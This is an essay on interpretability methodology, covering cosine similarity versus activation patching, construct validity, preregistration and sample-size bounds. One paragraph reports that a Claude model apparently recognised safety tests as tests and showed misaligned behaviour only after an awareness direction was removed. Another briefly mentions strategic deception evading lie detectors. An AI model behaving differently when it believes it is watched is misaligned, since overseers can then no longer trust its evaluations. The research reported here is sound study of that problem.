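Neuroscientists often can't intervene on the human brain, so they have looked for other evidence that it uses a representation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work on vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those representations predicted how people categorised the object. Predicting behaviour is a fairer test than an intervention effect because neither geometry nor patching defines behaviour.

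Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, applied this criterion to Llama-3-8B-Instruct by trying to predict whether it would answer correctly after they changed something irrelevant to the task. In one task, the model had to say whether a price lay between two bounds. A probe on the last prompt token predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.955 on familiar prompts, but 0.627 after the currency format changed. Their best method took the part of the new prompt's activation that held a key variable, copied it into prompts the model was known to answer correctly, and checked whether the output changed as it should. Its score fell only from 0.907 to 0.856, and it scored highest on eight of ten such changes.

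This result favours causal evidence, but it doesn't compare patching with cosine similarity. The choice of features explains only part of the result. A probe trained on the key variable itself fell from 0.955 to 0.693 on the price task, so most of the advantage on that task came from the testing method.

How well a representation predicts behaviour can also differ from how much the model uses it. Huang and colleagues found representations with strong causal effects that predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not its final answer is right. The model's confidence in its answer sometimes predicted correctness well but did not identify any mechanism. A prediction therefore helps to decide between two hypotheses only if the hypotheses imply different behaviour.

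Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model with a neuron that is active for doctors, and data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron could represent profession or gender. A researcher can find out which by testing the model on sentences about female doctors or male teachers, but not by collecting more data of the same kind. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) recommends the same kind of test, using new inputs that preserve the supposed mechanism but break the shortcuts that could imitate it.

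Transfer to new prompts is a weaker criterion. If the researcher measures transfer by steering or patching, it has the same circularity as any other causal score. But it lets the researcher use geometry to make predictions that could fail. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) used cosines to predict where a direction for correct answers would transfer. In Qwen and Llama, the direction from the science benchmark ARC was nearly perpendicular to the one from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions (absolute cosine below 0.09). Across three models, the ARC direction gained only 4.8 to 12.9 percentage points on TruthfulQA, compared with 38.1 to 51.8 for TruthfulQA's own direction. That fits the prediction, although it is easier to predict little transfer correctly than to predict a particular amount.

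Agreement among interventions is useful only if they could have failed for different reasons. Zeroing an attention head and replacing its output with an average both alter the same activation, and later layers can compensate for either change. Hu and colleagues describe two interventions in zebra finches that disagreed. Briefly silencing a brain region disrupted the birds' song at once, but permanently destroying it caused only a temporary deficit. The sudden silencing had also disrupted circuits downstream, so a researcher who relied on it alone would have overestimated the region's role.

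Disagreement can also reveal how a mechanism is organised. When researchers silenced one side of a region that mice use to plan movements, the planning activity recovered soon afterwards, but when they silenced both sides, it didn't recover by the end of the delay before the movement. Together, these results suggest that each side can maintain the plan and restore the other, which an average of the two effects would have hidden.

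### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists have the same problem with traits such as personality, which no test measures directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces their solution to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Different measures of the same thing should correlate (convergent validity), and they should correlate more strongly with each other than with measures of something else (discriminant validity). Researchers can check both by measuring several traits, each in several ways, and listing the correlations between the measurements in a multitrait-multimethod matrix. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts the two ideas to 56 AI benchmarks.

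A researcher could take 30 pairs of languages and use both cosine similarity and patching to measure how far each pair shares a mechanism for opposites and one for past tenses. Suppose cosine and patching transfer correlate at only 0.2 for opposites, while the cosine for opposites correlates at 0.8 with the cosine for past tenses. The cosines would then mostly reflect something other than a shared mechanism for opposites, such as how similar the two languages' activations are in general. Shared mechanisms could still explain some of the 0.8 correlation, because two closely related languages may share both.

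A high correlation between the measures wouldn't be conclusive, because differences in ability can produce it. The correlation is therefore stronger evidence of convergent validity when the cases compared have similar ability.

### Three views of what should settle a dispute

Joshi and colleagues argue that causal inference determines what a researcher may claim. They use Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, whose lowest rung covers associations, the next the effects of interventions, and the highest counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. On this view, a high cosine and a low patching score don't contradict each other, because the cosine measures an association and the patching score measures the effect of an intervention. A conflict arises only when someone uses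 the cosine to claim that the model uses a shared mechanism.

Joshi and colleagues had AI models classify 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often authors overstate their evidence. About half could be read as stronger than the method supported. This finding is more about wording than wrong results, since a word such as "encodes" may just be a convention in the field. The top two rungs of the causal ladder, interventions and counterfactuals, are closer together in a neural network than in medicine. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. The researcher still has to specify which other parts of the model stay fixed.

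Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want authors to state the assumptions that connect a score to a causal claim. For example, a patching effect supports a claim about a pathway only if the patch doesn't activate dormant or parallel pathways. If ablating a feature has no effect, this shows that the feature is unused only if the ablation removed all of it. Authors should also test at least one of their assumptions and explain how the conclusion would change if it were false.

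Their headline finding, that none of 30 papers had a section on these assumptions, is weak evidence because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, which wouldn't reveal such a section. A smaller audit is better evidence because one coder searched the main text of ten papers. None had a dedicated section, although six discussed some assumptions. Disclosing the assumptions shows readers where to look for the error, but not which measure is right.

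Nanda and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, put practical success first. Their team at Google DeepMind had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging progress by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations. In hindsight, the team thought it had learned little from these internal metrics. It learned more by testing whether probes built on the autoencoders would generalise better to unfamiliar data. It had predicted that they would, but they mostly did not.

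They also cite a success at Anthropic that doesn't seem to have required a full account of the mechanism. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in a set of safety tests, apparently because it recognised that they were tests. After researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from its activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. But that figure reflects the model's real tendencies only if the subtraction removed awareness of being tested and didn't cause the misbehaviour in some other way, so researchers still need to establish what the subtraction caused.

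Joshi and colleagues similarly object that success on a practical task is weak evidence about other situations unless it rules out explanations that would succeed on that task but fail elsewhere. Nanda and colleagues accept that a practical task can mislead. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions would do well on a test full of them but miss strategic deception. Nanda and colleagues also count a falsifiable prediction as a practical task when the goal is understanding.

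The choice depends on the goal. A developer who only wants to steer French answers with an English direction can ignore the cosine, as long as steering works on the relevant prompts without side effects. A researcher who claims that the two languages share a mechanism can count successful steering as one piece of evidence, but still has to state the claim precisely and test its assumptions.

### An ordered procedure

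The order of the checks matters because an early failure can make later results meaningless.

1. State the claim, the model, the site and the result that would count against it. "English and French share a mechanism for opposites" is too vague. "Removing $v_E$ at layer 12 lowers the French logit difference at least half as much as removing $v_F$" can fail.
2. Run positive controls. Two halves of the English data should give similar directions, and an activation from one French opposites prompt should work in another French prompt.
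3. Check that the model can do both tasks, and that the output score has room to move.
4. Take both measures at the same layer, token position and stage of generation, before the model has committed to an answer.
5. Apply nulls to both measures, such as directions for unrelated tasks and matched donor activations.
6. Test the intervention itself with a second kind of intervention and a second output score. If the claim involves two sites, patch both together, as Kadu and colleagues did.
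7. Write down what each hypothesis predicts about new, unaltered prompts, then run them.

If a positive control fails at step 2, as one of Reblitz-Richardson's did, the researcher can't draw a conclusion from that measure at that site. They can try another site, but should report the change.

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) proposes a different five-stage method, which moves from probing and patching to causal validation, robustness tests and use as a monitor. That order suits a search for a new feature. When two measures already disagree, it makes more sense to check first whether either could have given a different answer. Hu and colleagues recommend repeating such steps as evidence comes in. A failed prediction at step 7 may mean the claim in step 1 was about the wrong object, such as a single direction instead of a subspace.

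### An invented case

Suppose a model answers English opposites well but gets only 4 per cent of Welsh ones right. The directions for the two tasks have a cosine of 0.62, which suggests a shared mechanism. But when a researcher patches activations from English opposites prompts into Welsh synonym prompts, normalised recovery is 0.05, which suggests separate mechanisms.

At least three explanations fit these numbers:

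- The model has one mechanism for opposites, but doesn't know enough Welsh to turn "mawr" (big) into "bach" (small).
- It has a weak, separate mechanism for Welsh.
- It has no mechanism for Welsh opposites at all, and the cosine reflects the format of the prompts.

Each would give a low patching score, and each could give a cosine of 0.62. The procedure therefore stops at step 3.

The patching score is also too imprecise to interpret. When a model can't do the task, its two ordinary runs give almost the same logit difference, so the patch has almost no gap to close. Suppose the average logit difference is −1.0 on Welsh synonym prompts and −0.8 on Welsh opposites prompts. The gap is 0.2 logits, so a recovery of 0.05 is a shift of 0.01 logits. If the shift has a standard error of 0.1 logits, the 95 per cent confidence interval for recovery runs from −0.93 to 1.03, which includes both a strong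 effect in the wrong direction and complete transfer.

If French replaces Welsh, the model gets 80 per cent right. The cosine and the recovery stay the same, and the logit differences might be −2 and 4, a gap of 6. With the same standard error of 0.1, the interval for recovery is 0.02 to 0.08, so transfer from English to French is small at this site.

The researcher can now run checks that were impossible in Welsh. Suppose a French donor restores 0.80 of the gap and the control, an English synonym donor, restores 0.04. The French result shows that the patch works, and the English opposites donor (0.05) restores barely more than the control. If this holds at neighbouring layers, the researcher can conclude that English activations at these sites don't supply what the French task needs, even though the two directions are similar.

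The cosine still needs its own null, such as the cosine between $v_E$ and the French past-tense direction. If that cosine is only 0.15, the similarity is specific to opposites, but the two directions still don't seem to be interchangeable in the model at this site. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* reports such a mismatch in Qwen-3.5 9B, where directions had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 with one another but steering with them had no effect on behaviour.

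This still doesn't prove that the mechanisms are separate. They might meet at a site that nobody patched, or the French prompt's instruction might override the patch. Comparing errors on ordinary prompts can help. Suppose a researcher tests the model on the same 500 words in both languages, and it gets 20 per cent wrong in each. If the errors were unrelated, about 20 words would be wrong in both. A count of 70 would favour a shared mechanism, but it could also mean that some words have no clear opposite in either language.

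A better test is to find a rewording of the English prompt that makes the model worse at giving opposites but not synonyms, and then try its translation in French. The model should also get worse at French opposites if the two languages share a mechanism, which is less likely if the mechanisms are separate. A researcher could also fine-tune the model to give wrong opposites only in English and then test it in French, which would add an intervention that doesn't edit activations directly.

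### What each outcome permits

| Result | Strongest claim |
|---|---|
| A measure fails its positive control | No verdict from that measure at that site |
| The model can't do one of the tasks | No verdict on a shared mechanism |
| Cosine beats its nulls; patching works within each task but not between them | The directions are similar, but activations don't transfer at the tested sites |
| Cosine is at chance; patching between tasks beats matched controls | One task's activations can affect the other in a task-specific way; the cosine missed the reason |
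| Both beat their nulls, but predictions about new prompts fail | The tasks share something on the tested prompts, and it may not generalise |
| Both beat their nulls, ablation agrees and predictions succeed | A shared mechanism is the best explanation for this model and these tasks |
| Both are at chance, although positive controls work | No sign of a shared mechanism at the tested sites |
| The result depends on reasonable analysis choices | No single verdict; report which choices matter |

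Even the strongest result doesn't show that the shared mechanism is the only one. The model may also produce the same answer through another mechanism that the tests didn't cover.

### Sample size

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats a patching score as an estimate of an average over a stated set of prompts and interventions. If each score lies between 0 and 1 and the prompts are independent, the number needed to estimate the average to within $\varepsilon$, with an error probability of $\delta$, is at most

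$$n \ge \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

At 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives 738 prompts for a margin of 0.05 and 185 for a margin of 0.1. With 25 prompts, the margin is 0.27, so an observed transfer of 0.05 would be compatible with a true value as high as 0.32. The formula allows for the largest possible variation in the scores, so fewer prompts may be enough when the scores vary little.

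It also assumes that the researcher chose the number of prompts in advance. Someone who checks after 100, 500 and 1,000 prompts, and stops when the result looks good, has several chances to be misled. Asiaee recommends confidence sequences, which stay valid however often the researcher checks. The simplest version gives a margin of 0.11 at 738 prompts, about twice as wide as when the number is fixed in advance. A more efficient version reduced the number of tests needed by a factor of 10 to 30 in Asiaee's experiments. In tests on image classifiers and GPT-2 small, the data didn't support some apparent differences between methods.

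Asiaee keeps scores between 0 and 1 by setting negative recoveries to 0 and those above 1 to 1. When transfer is close to zero, this makes the average too high, because random negative values become 0 while random positive ones remain. A matched control clipped the same way would show how much of a score of 0.05 comes from this effect.

### Preregistration and defensible choices

Even with enough prompts, the conclusion can depend on how the researcher analyses them. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured this for circuits in GPT-2 small on the "Mary and John" task. Mahale varied seven choices, including how to replace removed signals and which score to use, and took every option from published code. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how many components it involves.

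Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Two of these chosen at random led to different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement (41.1 per cent) attributed the behaviour to many components, mainly in early layers, and the next most common (28.5 per cent) to a few components, mainly in late layers.

Part of this instability comes from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and ignored size in the statements, the rate of disagreement fell to 27.1 per cent. Circuits of a fixed size were also more stable than random ones. Tests on models with known circuits might rule out some of the combinations, since an option that appears in published code isn't necessarily a good one. The study covers one small model and one task, but 27 per cent is still a high rate of disagreement about something as basic as which layers matter.

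Geometric measures have a similar problem. Khaous and Wisniewski (*A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, 2026) compared 27 representations of speech with the known acoustic arrangement of vowels in 15 languages. Pre-trained models matched it better than simple spectral features, by 0.0545 on the RSA score. Swapping in different vowels, while keeping their number the same, moved that gap by 0.146 on average. Changing the number of vowels from five to 28 moved it by only 0.005.

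The ranking of models stayed the same after these changes, but the ranking of languages didn't. For the opposites task, this suggests that the choice of words could matter more than the choice between RSA and CKA, although nobody has tested that. Khaous and Wisniewski also warn that a repeatable result can be wrong. If the software made the same error in measuring every vowel, two halves of the data would still agree.

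Preregistration limits a researcher's freedom to choose an analysis after seeing its result. Mahale fixed the plan and thresholds before the main run, drafted one abstract for each possible outcome, and kept a dated record of every deviation. For a disagreement between cosine similarity and patching, the plan should specify the layers, donors, nulls and output scores, and which results would lead to no verdict.

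A preregistered analysis is still only one of several reasonable ones, so the researcher should also report the others. In the French case, two layers, three sets of words, two output scores and two kinds of control make 24 analyses. These share a model and much of their data, so it would be wrong to calculate a p-value as if they were independent. But the researcher can report how many support each conclusion. Mahale's criterion requires the most common conclusion to reach a share fixed in advance, such as 80, 90 or 95 per cent. If 22 of the 24 analyses find no transfer, the share is 92 per cent, which meets the first two thresholds but not the third. If only 13 do, it is more useful to report which choice the result depends on. For instance, transfer might appear at one layer and not at the other.
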